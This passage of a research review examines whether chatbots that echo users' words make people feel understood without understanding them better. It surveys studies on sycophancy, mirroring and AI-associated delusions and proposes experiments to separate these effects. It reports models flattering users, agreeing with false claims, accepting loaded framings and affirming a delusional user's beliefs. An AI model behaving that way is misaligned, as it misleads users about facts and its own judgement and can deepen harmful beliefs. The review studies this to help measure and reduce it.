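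### What might reconcile the results

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it difficult to identify the cause of any disagreement.

| Study | What the chatbot matched | System | Effect of matching | Closest question to perceived understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linnemann and Jucks | Words | Voice system | Less mentally demanding, more likeable | None (usability and trust) |
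| Spillner and Wenig | Words, then sentence structure too | Templates and rules | Less effort and frustration | None |
| Pichl and colleagues | Short messages with pronouns swapped | Mostly scripted replies | 0.04 higher rating, probably not significant | None (overall rating) |
| Cox and colleagues | The previous week's answers | Scripted replies | Seemed more engaged and intelligent | Whether the chatbot paid attention |
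| Brandt and Wang | Tone | GPT-4.1-nano | Less satisfying, seemed less adaptive | One of four statements on personalisation |
| Castiello and colleagues | Personality | GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | Stronger affiliation | One of six statements on affiliation |

One possible explanation is that matching words saves the user work, while matching style, such as a casual tone, does not. If a user asks about a film's "story" and the chatbot also says "story", the user doesn't have to check whether "plot" means the same thing. This would explain why the clearest benefits of word matching are less effort and frustration. It would also mean that word matching can make a chatbot easier to follow without making it seem more understanding.

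But the experiments on word matching also used older systems, which had more room to improve. Konrad's baseline version could only fill in templates. The WildChat figures suggest that current models reuse many of their users' nouns without being told to, so asking for more matching might change little. On average, Brandt and Wang's fixed chatbot already matched its users' style as closely as the adaptive one did.

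Researchers may learn more from a current model by reducing its mirroring. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (Schaaij, Boumans and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Srivastava and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo either to match or to avoid users' wording while helping them plan a trip. Measures of shared wording showed that the model followed the instructions. But, as in the map game, avoiding someone's words can itself be unpleasant. A traveller who asks about "cheap flights" and reads about "inexpensive air travel" might feel corrected, so the experiment would need a third version with no instruction about wording.

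Brandt and Wang argue that people respond better to personalisation they can see and control, and their adaptive chatbot changed its style without telling users. But Konrad's matching was just as covert, and people found it less frustrating to use, so visibility explains less than Brandt and Wang's argument suggests. Their other evidence is mixed. In the same experiment, people who designed a picture to represent the chatbot reported more rapport than people who chose one from a gallery, but not significantly more than people who had no picture.

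When people do notice matching, their reaction may depend on what they think it is for. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment with 224 people in which a chatbot matched users' opinions instead of their words. Agreement increased trust when the chatbot's manner was neutral, but made it seem less authentic and reduced trust when it was also full of compliments. People might accept a repeated word as a useful confirmation but dislike imitation that seems meant to charm them.

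A preference for stability best fits the results of the two experiments with recent models. Castiello and colleagues set each chatbot's personality before the conversation and kept it fixed, and people preferred the one that resembled them. Brandt and Wang's software could change the chatbot's tone at every turn, and people preferred the version without those changes. This explanation is still a guess, because the experiments also differed in what they matched and what they compared it with. Researchers could test it by giving two groups chatbots with the same average style, constant for one group and varying from turn to turn for the other.

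None of these experiments asked users how well a current model had understood them while keeping its answer the same and varying only whether the reply echoed, paraphrased or acknowledged the request. Detecting a small difference (*d* = 0.2) with 80% power would take about 390 people in each group, more than any of the laboratory studies recruited in total. About 200 people would be enough if each person rated both kinds of reply and those ratings were moderately correlated.

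## Whether feeling understood tracks being understood

Even if users felt better understood when a model echoed their words than when it paraphrased them, the feeling could be justified. The problem would be inflation, where perceived understanding rises more than comprehension does.

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions. ELIZA had no representation of what the words meant, but Weizenbaum later wrote that users confided in it and treated it as though it understood them. Riehm (2026), in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, points out that this account is Weizenbaum's own recollection and not a record of observations. The account is a good reason to test whether users feel more understood than they are, but weak evidence that they do.

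### Measuring inflation

A test would have to vary a reply's wording separately from whether the model interpreted the request correctly. Participants could read a brief saying that they want to delete merged branches, then ask an assistant to clean up the "stale" ones. The reply would begin with either an echo of the request or a paraphrase of how the assistant interpreted it, followed by a list of branches to delete. The assistant would take "stale" to mean merged in half the replies and untouched since spring in the other half. Without the list, the correct and mistaken echoes would be identical.

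Participants would then rate how well the assistant understood them, from 1 to 7. These average ratings are invented:

| Start of the reply | Correct interpretation | Mistaken interpretation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Echo | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

Echoing the user's words raises the rating for feeling understood by 0.4 points when the assistant is right and by 1.2 when it is wrong. Echoing doesn't change how well the assistant understood the user in either case, so both increases are inflation, but the larger one does more harm. Users can detect errors from this feeling only if they feel less understood when the assistant is wrong, and echoing shrinks that difference from 1.9 points to 1.1. If individual ratings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, a correct reply would be rated higher than a mistaken one about 81% of the time with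 paraphrases and 70% of the time with echoes.

Riehm borrows the distinction between tracking accuracy and directional bias from research on couples. Tracking accuracy is how closely a judgement follows the facts, and directional bias is how far it tends to be above or below them. Someone who adds a point to every rating is biased but can still tell good replies from bad ones. In the table, echoing both increases bias and reduces tracking accuracy.

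The table can't show which wording is responsible, though. Suppose a bare "Okay" followed by the same list scored 5.5 when right and 4.4 when wrong. The echo would then add 0.4 to both scores and leave the gap unchanged, so the difference between the rows would come from paraphrases exposing mistakes. An experiment therefore needs this third kind of reply. It should also record what users do, such as whether they approve the wrong deletions, because a gap in ratings can shrink simply because scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise.

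No published study appears to have run this experiment. Cox and colleagues compared quotations with paraphrases but did not plant mistakes in either. They could have made their chatbot retrieve the wrong prewritten paraphrase, so that someone who said flossing prevents gum disease would read that they floss for fresher breath.

### Answers that repeat the question

The closest work on wording and accuracy concerns systems that answer factual questions. In *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with a smaller existing system built for this task, which they trained on similar conversations. Both systems could consult retrieved passages. The researchers called an answer faithful if it answered the question and a reference passage supported it. "Castellano" would be an unfaithful answer to "What is the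 capital of Spain?" even if the word appeared in the passage.

Raters then saw answers from both systems, along with the reference passage, and could choose one, both or neither.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Smaller system |
|---|---|---|
| Question's words repeated in the answer | 37% | 9% |
| Faithful answers in a separate test | 40% | 58% |
| How often raters chose its answer | 70% | 33% |
| Chosen answers that were unfaithful | 48% | 15% |

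Chiesurin and colleagues conclude that repetition strongly influenced the raters, who often relied on it instead of judging accuracy. The 48% figure is less alarming than it looks because about 60% of GPT-3's answers were unfaithful to begin with. If the raters saw the same mix of answers as in the separate test, they chose GPT-3's answer about 93% of the time when it was faithful and 56% when it was not. For the smaller system, the figures would be 49% and 12%.

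On this estimate, raters chose faithful answers about 37 percentage points more often than unfaithful ones for both systems. But they were still more likely to choose an unfaithful answer from GPT-3 than a faithful one from the smaller system. That looks more like a bias in GPT-3's favour than a failure to notice errors.

Repetition may not have caused the bias, since GPT-3's answers were also longer, averaging 24 words compared with 9, and were more often complete sentences. An unfaithful answer also doesn't always reflect a misunderstanding, because GPT-3 often added information that could have been true but wasn't in the passage.

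In a second experiment, Chiesurin and colleagues edited 15 pairs of answers so that the two answers in each pair differed only in how much of the question they repeated. People trusted the more repetitive answer in 58% of judgements and the less repetitive one in 32%. All the answers were faithful and participants knew it, so the result shows that repetition can make people trust a correct answer more, but not that it hides mistakes.

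In other pairs, people trusted short complete sentences over fragments (66% to 26%) and answers without pronouns over answers with them (49% to 31%). "The capital of Spain is Madrid" makes sense on its own, while "Madrid" depends on the question. A preference for self-contained answers could explain all three results more simply.

Repetition can also distort automatic measures. One common check counts the words an answer shares with its source. Because the source often contains words from the question, repeating the question can raise the score. When Chiesurin and colleagues excluded the question's words, GPT-3's score fell by 5.8 points and the smaller system's by 2.3. GPT-3 still scored higher, although human judges had found it less faithful. An experiment that measured comprehension this way could therefore fail to detect inflation.

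### Clarifying questions and planted errors

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured perceived understanding and also planted errors, but they varied clarifying questions instead of repeated wording. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying a car. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before replying.

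Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week but had not said who should install it. The assistant could ask about that preference. Two of the three replies each participant received then broke one requirement. For example, a reply might follow the user's answer by recommending a lock they could install themselves, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive.

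Participants could find the error by comparing the reply with the brief, which stayed on the screen. They could accept the reply unchanged or mark parts of it for revision. All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
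| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose about as much for correct replies as for flawed ones, so the gap between them went from 22 to 24 percentage points. In Riehm's terms, the questions made people more lenient without making them worse at telling good replies from bad.

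Whether the extra acceptance is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 replies contain a mistake and the study's percentages still apply, users would accept about 143 more correct replies and six or seven more flawed ones without asking for changes. That could be worthwhile when choosing earbuds but too risky when deleting unmerged work.

The increase in perceived understanding was partly justified. The assistant that asked questions followed the preferences people had just stated, rather than picking an option at random as it did without questions. But its replies broke the fixed requirements equally often in both groups, and participants rated a single statement that covered both requirements and preferences. They rated it only once, after all three decisions, so their ratings can't show whether they felt less understood by the flawed replies.

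People accepted 60% of the flawed replies when the error was in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 43% when the error was in a part it had not asked about, close to the 39% in the group without questions. They also described the error in their revision requests less often when it was in the part the assistant had asked about (23% against 37%).

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the reply may make that part of the decision feel settled, as grounding does between people. Alternatively, people may read a paragraph less critically when it matches their preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the paragraphs that followed a question were also the personalised ones. A follow-up could take some people's preferences from a form they had filled in earlier, so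 that the assistant could personalise the reply without asking a question.

People who had answered the questions had already thought about two of the three parts, so some of the reduction in their reviewing time may be harmless. Across both groups, people who later said they had noticed the specific error still kept the flawed paragraph 24% of the time, so overlooking the error was not the only problem. Those who had only suspected something was wrong kept it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing.

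Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so asking users about trust would not have revealed these effects. Asking about their habits might also mislead. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when working with AI. These errors were relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an error of this kind, but only one found a factual error that required checking a source.

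This evidence bears on mirroring only indirectly, because Zheng and colleagues did not vary how much the assistant reused people's words. Like an echo, a clarifying question can signal to the user that the assistant has taken in the request. But the question also collects information and improves the reply, while an echo tells the user nothing new. Any rise in perceived understanding from an echo would therefore be harder to justify, though it could also be much smaller.

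In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations also made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave readers a way to detect the error. A paraphrase can likewise reveal a misunderstanding that repeating the user's own words would hide.

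### Feeling understood by an emotional-support agent

In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared perceived understanding with accuracy outside the laboratory. Over 14 days, 19 people talked to an AI companion about events in their lives, in 1,093 sessions in total. From each description, the system estimated how pleasant and how intense the person's feelings were, and how much in control the person felt. The person rated the same three things on nine-point scales without seeing the estimates. The estimates of pleasantness were off by 1.2 points on average.

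On average, people rated how well the companion had understood them at 5.45 out of 7. If this feeling tracked the accuracy of the estimates, larger errors should go with lower ratings, giving negative correlations. The 95% intervals for the correlations were −.17 to .15 for pleasantness, −.08 to .13 for intensity and −.05 to .26 for control, so any relationship in the expected direction is likely to be weak.

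However, the estimates captured only a small part of what a user would want the companion to understand. It could correctly infer that someone felt miserable but wrongly blame their job when the cause was a quarrel with their brother. Participants said they felt understood when the companion clarified the situation and acknowledged their emotion before giving advice. They also corrected it about missing context, faulty memories and unsuitable suggestions, as well as emotions. Perceived understanding may have tracked these things better than it tracked the estimates.

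The ratings may also have been too high. A rating of 4 or below prompted the user to write a correction, so someone in a hurry had a reason to choose 5. That would reduce the variation in ratings and make a correlation harder to detect.

Low ratings did carry some information, though. Among the 12 people who had sessions both with and without corrections, feelings became less pleasant by an average of 0.27 points in the sessions with corrections and more pleasant by 0.56 in the others. The corrections may have marked conversations in which the companion got something wrong. But people whose mood was worsening for other reasons might also have given lower ratings.

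### When the feeling is earned

People may sometimes feel better understood by an AI because it did understand them better. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-generated messages made recipients feel more heard than messages from people did, and that the AI was better at detecting emotions. According to the researchers' university, the University of Southern California (USC, 2024), the people who wrote the messages had no special training. Independent raters found that the AI offered more emotional support without giving too much practical advice.

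On average, then, perceived understanding and accuracy rose together. But averages can't show whether the messages that identified emotions most accurately also made people feel most heard. The AI might have been better at detecting emotions and separately better at writing in a supportive style, with only the style affecting recipients. Comparing each message's accuracy with how heard its recipient felt would help show whether the two are linked.

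Yin and colleagues also told some recipients that a message came from an AI and others that it came from a person, whether or not this was true. People felt less heard when they thought the message came from an AI. This is the reverse of inflation, since the label lowered perceived understanding without changing the message.

The benefit of an AI's message and the penalty for labeling it as AI were about the same size. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes in its review of the experiment that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. Chatbot users normally know they are talking to an AI, so the penalty might offset some of the inflation in how understood they feel. But it wouldn't help them notice errors, because a penalty on every reply lowers the average without changing the gap between good and bad replies.

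Later work supports the finding about labels. *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, from Neuroscience News, reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and received AI-generated replies. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when these were labeled as written by a person. Those who suspected that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings. Because every reply came from an AI, the studies could not retest whether AI detects emotions better than people do.

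People's preferences do not simply follow their ratings either. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this finding for people who could choose their source of support, which participants in most earlier experiments could not do.

Feeling understood is an unreliable sign of being understood between people too. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* reports that research on couples has found mixed links between feeling understood and a partner's actual accuracy. According to ZME Science, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania concluded from 11 experiments with 3,396 adults that speakers confuse listening well with agreeing, and so can feel unheard by someone who listened carefully but disagreed.

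*Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation* (Collins, Minson and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,225 people. Listeners' minds wandered 24% of the time, and speakers consistently overestimated how attentive their listeners were. Attentive and inattentive listeners behaved almost identically. People also overestimated the attention of listeners who couldn't hear the speaker's words at all but had an incentive to act as if they could.

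## How mirroring relates to sycophancy

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with or validation of a user, at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. The Pennsylvania experiments suggest that people confuse listening with agreeing, so a sycophantic model could also seem to understand its users well. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, treat sycophancy as a kind of mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's views or self-image. Lexical mirroring is different, since a model can repeat a user's words while disagreeing, or agree without repeating them.

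### Words, framing, opinion and tone

Suppose a furious user says that a colleague, Dana, sabotaged them by telling a project meeting that the user's survey was too small to support its conclusion. The user asks how to stop it happening again. "Sabotage" implies that Dana meant to do harm, but the user's only evidence of that is the criticism itself.

A model can take four things from this message. It can reuse the word "sabotage", adopt the framing that the problem to solve is Dana rather than the survey, agree with the opinion that Dana meant to do harm, and match the user's angry tone. The replies below combine these in different ways.

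| Reply | Repeats the word | Accepts the framing | Endorses the opinion | Matches the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I wouldn't call this sabotage. Was the survey big enough?" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Dana set out to make you look bad. Tell your manager." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Next time, talk to your manager before Dana can." | No | Yes | Not stated | No |
| "Ugh, what a horrible meeting! Still, a small survey is a fair thing to bring up." | No | No | No | Yes |

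The first reply mirrors the user's word but disputes the claim. The second endorses the claim without using the word, so a count of repeated words would wrongly rank the first as more sycophantic. The third never mentions Dana's motives, but its advice makes most sense if Dana is an opponent.

Repeating a user's words is a poor sign of agreement, partly because it is hard to deny a claim without naming it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model endorses a user's claim of sabotage in half of its replies and disputes it in the other half, and writes "sabotage" in 80% of the replies that endorse the claim and 70% of those that dispute it. Of the replies containing the word, 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35), or about 53%, would endorse the claim, compared with 50% of all replies.

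### How researchers divide up sycophancy

In an early test of sycophancy, described in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, even though they could identify the real poet when asked directly. The paper calls this mimicry. Repeating the name concedes the user's mistake, because a reply that praises the wrong poet's imagery accepts a false claim about who wrote the poem. The test works much like the loaded questions about German political parties.

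*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people, because most requests for advice have no answer that researchers can look up. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the positive self-image that someone wants to maintain. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, covers five behaviours, including accepting the user's framing when it deserves a challenge. In one example, someone who had had bad falls on a longboard and nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for doing so, while a person replied that fear is a valuable friend.

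On 3,027 open-ended questions, eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies on average, compared with 60% for people. This gap is hard to explain by the models' longer replies, since a longer reply has more room to raise a doubt. But the human figure shows that accepting the framing is often just part of answering a question. That figure may also be a low benchmark, because people can be blunter with strangers than a friend or a professional would be. Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human replies as the correct ones.

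In another example from the ELEPHANT paper, a user asks how to approach a "difficult coworker". A model accepts this framing if it treats the coworker as difficult, whether it writes "your difficult coworker" or "this person". ELEPHANT doesn't record which wording the model uses. It does measure emotional validation, which models offered in 76% of replies and people in 22%. Emotional validation is similar to matching the user's tone, but a model can validate an emotion without matching the tone, for example by calmly telling an anxious user that their anxiety is understandable.

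In *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), Du, Lyu and colleagues distinguish agreeing with a false fact (informational sycophancy), agreeing with a doubtful interpretation (cognitive sycophancy) and uncritically reinforcing an emotion (affective sycophancy). In their example of affective sycophancy, which is very close to the sabotage case, a user is furious with a colleague, and the AI replies that the user is right to be that angry and that anyone would feel the same.

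That reply matches the user's mood and also gives the opinion that the anger is justified. The reply about the horrible meeting shows that a model can do one without the other. Studies of affective sycophancy should probably score the two separately.

Du and colleagues also contrast sycophancy with empathy. Empathy requires understanding another person's perspective as well as responding to their feelings, and sycophancy can imitate it by echoing those feelings or agreeing. In people, they distinguish the two partly by motive, since flatterers usually want something. They accept that AI systems have no such goals, so a model's replies have to show the difference. If a user complained about being criticised in front of their manager, asking whether the manager's presence was the worst part would show some understanding of the situation, while an angry exclamation would suit almost any complaint.

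Their paper is theoretical and reports no new data. It predicts that sycophancy does more harm when a reply draws on personal details, and less when the AI also prompts the user to reflect, for instance by asking whether there could be another explanation.

Researchers' categories may not match what users notice. None of the tests that Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* measured how people perceive sycophantic replies. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as flattery) and excitement. Chatbots rated higher on excitement, the group closest to emotional tone, tended to make a favourable impression, while those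 rated higher on obsequiousness tended to make an unfavourable one. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic.

None of the eight statements in the final scale concerns repeated words. The statement about questioning the user's assumptions belonged to the same group as those about agreement, so readers may not separate framing from opinion as the table above does. But the researchers used conversations in which a model was told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them, so framing and opinion would usually have changed together. This makes it hard to tell whether readers can separate them.

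### Agreement when a model knows its user

Jain and colleagues tested whether models become more sycophantic when they have a history with the user. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these histories to several models along with new requests and measured two kinds of sycophancy.

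Agreement sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. To measure it, the researchers took ten conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They rewrote each one as a request for advice that any student might send, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

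The models answered with no history, with a student's full chat history, or with a "memory profile" that summarized the student based on those chats. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
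| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

Gemini's rate more than doubled when the prompt included a memory profile, but the same prompt also told the model to personalise its reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the instruction with an empty profile, or the profile without the instruction.

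The researchers also tried long histories made of unrelated, machine-generated conversations. These raised agreement by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, although they contained nothing about the student. Some of the increase in agreement therefore has nothing to do with mirroring the student's earlier words or views. A long input may simply weaken whatever normally leads a model to object. (Llama coped so badly with long histories that the researchers had to discard some of its output as gibberish.)

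Perspective sycophancy means reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely, even without saying that the user is right. To study this, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain a possible government policy on topics such as immigration. Each student read one explanation based on their chat history and one written without it, and rated on a four-point scale how similar each was to their own political views.

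The history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could work out the student's politics from the chats. Students rated the model's guess about their views on a scale from −2 to 2, and each extra point was associated with explanations 0.20 points closer to the student's views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess was therefore associated with explanations about 0.4 points closer for Claude and 0.24 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini than no guess at all.

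A model must identify a user's political views to reflect them reliably, but it can repeat the word "sabotage" without working out what the user believes. Perspective mirroring is thus better evidence of comprehension than repeated wording, though it can still be bad for the user. Jain and colleagues concede that whether such mirroring is excessive depends on a value judgement. A conservative student might reasonably want a conservative example of a tax policy, or want to hear what the other side proposes.

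They did not measure whether the models borrowed the students' vocabulary, and they leave style, tone and emotion to future research.

### Agreement and praise inside the model

If agreement and repeated wording came from one internal process, reducing either should reduce the other. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on agreement and praise in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*.

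One study compared sycophantic agreement (going along with a false claim), genuine agreement (accepting a true one) and praise of the user. In one set of examples, the user says what they think 18 − 12 is and asks the model for the answer. If the user says 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic, but if both say 6, it is genuine. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so ignorance can't explain the wrong answers.

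A model represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged these lists over examples that showed the behaviour and subtracted the average over examples that did not:

w = average(with the behaviour) − average(without it)

The result, w, is a direction in the model's internal space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about .99, so the model represented both simply as agreement. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about .07, though it rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below .2 with both in every layer.

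Directions can differ without affecting what the model writes, so the researchers also added multiples of each direction to the model's internal state as it answered. Strengthening the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept many more false claims but hardly changed how often it accepted true ones or praised the user. The other two directions also mainly affected the behaviors they represented, and the researchers found the same pattern in two other models.

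The model echoed the user exactly both when it answered "5" to a user who said 5 and when it answered "6" to a user who said 6, but it produced the two answers from different internal states. This is further reason to doubt that counting echoes can measure sycophancy.

Nobody appears to have tested wording in the same way. Vennemeyer and colleagues mention mimicry as another form of sycophancy but did not test it. Other researchers have found attention heads that copy words from the conversation, but have not compared them with the directions for agreement. Researchers could collect pairs of replies that express the same opinion about Dana, one using "sabotage" and the other "undermining", and subtract the model's activations for one from those for the other to find a direction for reusing the user's word. If weakening that direction made the model use its own words without changing its opinions,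 mirroring and agreement would be separable too.

Even if mirroring and sycophancy have separate internal directions, they could occur together in ordinary replies. Training might reward both, for example, if raters like replies that sound familiar and replies that take their side. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference data developers use for training rewards social sycophancy. Separate directions would let developers reduce one behaviour without the other, but a model trained not to flatter users might still mirror their wording.

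### Courtesy or concession?

On one view, using the user's words is a courtesy, like the word matching that made the film chatbot Konrad less frustrating. Even repeating a loaded word like "sabotage" can be useful. A reply could say that for the feedback to be sabotage, Dana would have to have known the survey was big enough. This takes the user's word seriously and gives them a claim they can check. An assistant that pointedly wrote "the feedback" instead might seem to be scolding the user, who could then ignore the rest of its advice.

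The opposing view is that a loaded word can imply a claim. "Here is how to respond to the sabotage" assumes that sabotage happened without saying so, which makes the claim harder to notice and question than an explicit statement such as "Dana did this on purpose". A user might take the repeated word as a sign that the assistant accepts the claim, and people already check replies less carefully after answering an assistant's clarifying questions.

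Mirroring a user's word can be sycophantic or harmless, depending on the word and how the model uses it. If a user alleges sabotage, a reply that refers to "the sabotage" presupposes the claim, "what you describe as sabotage" attributes it to the user, and "this wasn't sabotage" denies it. All three score the same on a count of repeated words. Repeating a neutral term, such as "story" for a film's plot, concedes nothing because the term carries no disputed claim.

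There is some indirect evidence that users overlook this kind of agreement. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) analysed debates between 166 American adults and GPT-4o on topics such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. The model was told to argue against each person's opinion. For about half of the participants, it also had details including their age, job and views on related questions.

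After at least ten minutes, people's opinions showed no statistically significant change beyond that of a comparison group who had only read an opposing statement. The model's position moved by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, or 1.5 points if it had personal details. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation increased the shift, but their averages imply a *p* value of about .10 for that difference.

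The model clearly shifted toward the user's position, but the design makes the shift look more one-sided than it was. The model started at the opposite end of the scale from the user, so it had little room to move in any other direction. On average, it ended up nearer the middle and did not switch sides. Some of this movement may have been reasonable, since a good debater concedes good points. But the model changed its position after about 40% of the messages that appealed to emotion and 41% of those that used logical argument.

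People noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much. With the standard chatbot, it narrowed by about 44% of the scale, while people rated the change at about 29%. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different questions.

In one debate, a participant called it "dystopian" for companies to sell every piece of information about people's movements. The model replied that it understood the concern and that such data collection can feel intrusive, and its position moved towards the participant's. The part of the reply that Jiang and colleagues quote accepts the participant's framing without using the word "dystopian", so a rule against repeating loaded words would not have prevented the shift.

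The study didn't vary wording, so it can't show whether repeating a user's terms makes agreement harder to notice. The courtesy view seems right for neutral words. The concession view is more plausible for loaded words that a reply uses as though they were settled fact, but it remains a hypothesis.

### Mirroring in AI-associated delusions

The most serious worry about mirroring concerns people who develop delusions while using chatbots. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, review these cases, which they define as persistent false beliefs that take shape through sustained interaction with an AI. They propose that three features of chatbots may combine to produce an "amplification spiral":

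1. The chatbot matches the user's words and grammar, which they call linguistic alignment.
2. It generates new content around the user's own ideas and history.
3. It validates the user's beliefs without testing them against reality, which they call sycophancy.

Augustin and colleagues distinguish mirroring from sycophancy because a chatbot could match someone's wording without validating anything. They present the spiral into delusion as a hypothesis. There is evidence for each feature separately, but nobody has shown that they combine in this way, and no reported case establishes that a chatbot caused a delusion.

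The evidence on wording is the most limited. It comes mainly from studies of ordinary conversations, such as the WildChat analysis by Chen and colleagues, which did not look at delusions. Augustin and colleagues also cite a finding that chatbots often rephrased and built on what delusional users said. But rephrasing replaces the user's words, so it is better evidence that a chatbot adopted someone's ideas than that it mirrored their language. Augustin and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish how much matching occurs in these conversations and whether more of it raises the risk.

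In one case from a media report, a man who believed that a Gemini chatbot was his romantic partner wrote in a panic that he couldn't reach it. The chatbot answered, "You have reached me. I am right here." Augustin and colleagues point to the unusually short reply as a sign that the chatbot was adapting to him, and it also repeats his word "reach". But surely it is more worrying that the reply affirms that he had a partner to lose and that she is back. "Don't worry, I never left" would have affirmed the same thing without repeating "reach".

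Augustin and colleagues suspect that sycophancy matters most of the three. In the largest analysis of such chats they found, covering 19 users and 391,562 messages, more than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic. The users' conversations had already become delusional, so the figure can't show how often sycophancy leads to delusions. In a separate analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, severe distortions of reality appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. People who are becoming unwell may also turn to chatbots more, which would link heavy use with delusions even if the chatbots had no effect.

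Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions, but they could learn more from existing chat logs. They could count how often a chatbot reuses a user's distinctive terms, with pseudo-dyads (messages paired from unrelated conversations) as a baseline, and separately label whether each chatbot message endorses the user's belief. If reuse predicted growing certainty in the user even among messages that did not endorse the belief, wording would deserve more attention. If only endorsement predicted it, changing a chatbot's vocabulary would probably do little good.

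### Separating vocabulary from opinion

A direct experiment would vary the reply's vocabulary and opinion separately, holding one fixed while changing the other. This is difficult because replacing "sabotage" with "comments", for example, also removes a claim about motives. One solution is for every reply to state its opinion openly.

Participants could imagine that they had sent the message about Dana and then read a reply. In the first set of replies, the assistant always says that it can't tell whether Dana meant any harm, and gives the same advice. The replies differ only in whether the assistant later refers to the event as "the sabotage", "what you call sabotage" or "Dana's comments". In the second set, the assistant always refers to the event as "what you call sabotage", but says that Dana probably meant harm, that Dana probably didn't, or that it can't tell.

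Participants would estimate how likely it is that Dana meant harm, and how likely the assistant thinks it is. If mirroring is only a courtesy, the three terms should make little difference to either estimate. If saying "the sabotage" implicitly accepts the claim, it should raise participants' own estimate, perhaps from 50% to 60%, while their estimate of the assistant's opinion stays near 50%. That would mean the word had influenced participants without their noticing any agreement. "What you call sabotage" should have a smaller effect, even though it repeats the word.

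The experiment would also need to test a neutral term, such as "story" for a film's plot. If repeating that term also made people more confident in an unrelated opinion they held, the cause would be a general effect of mirroring, such as how easy the reply is to read, rather than a conceded premise.

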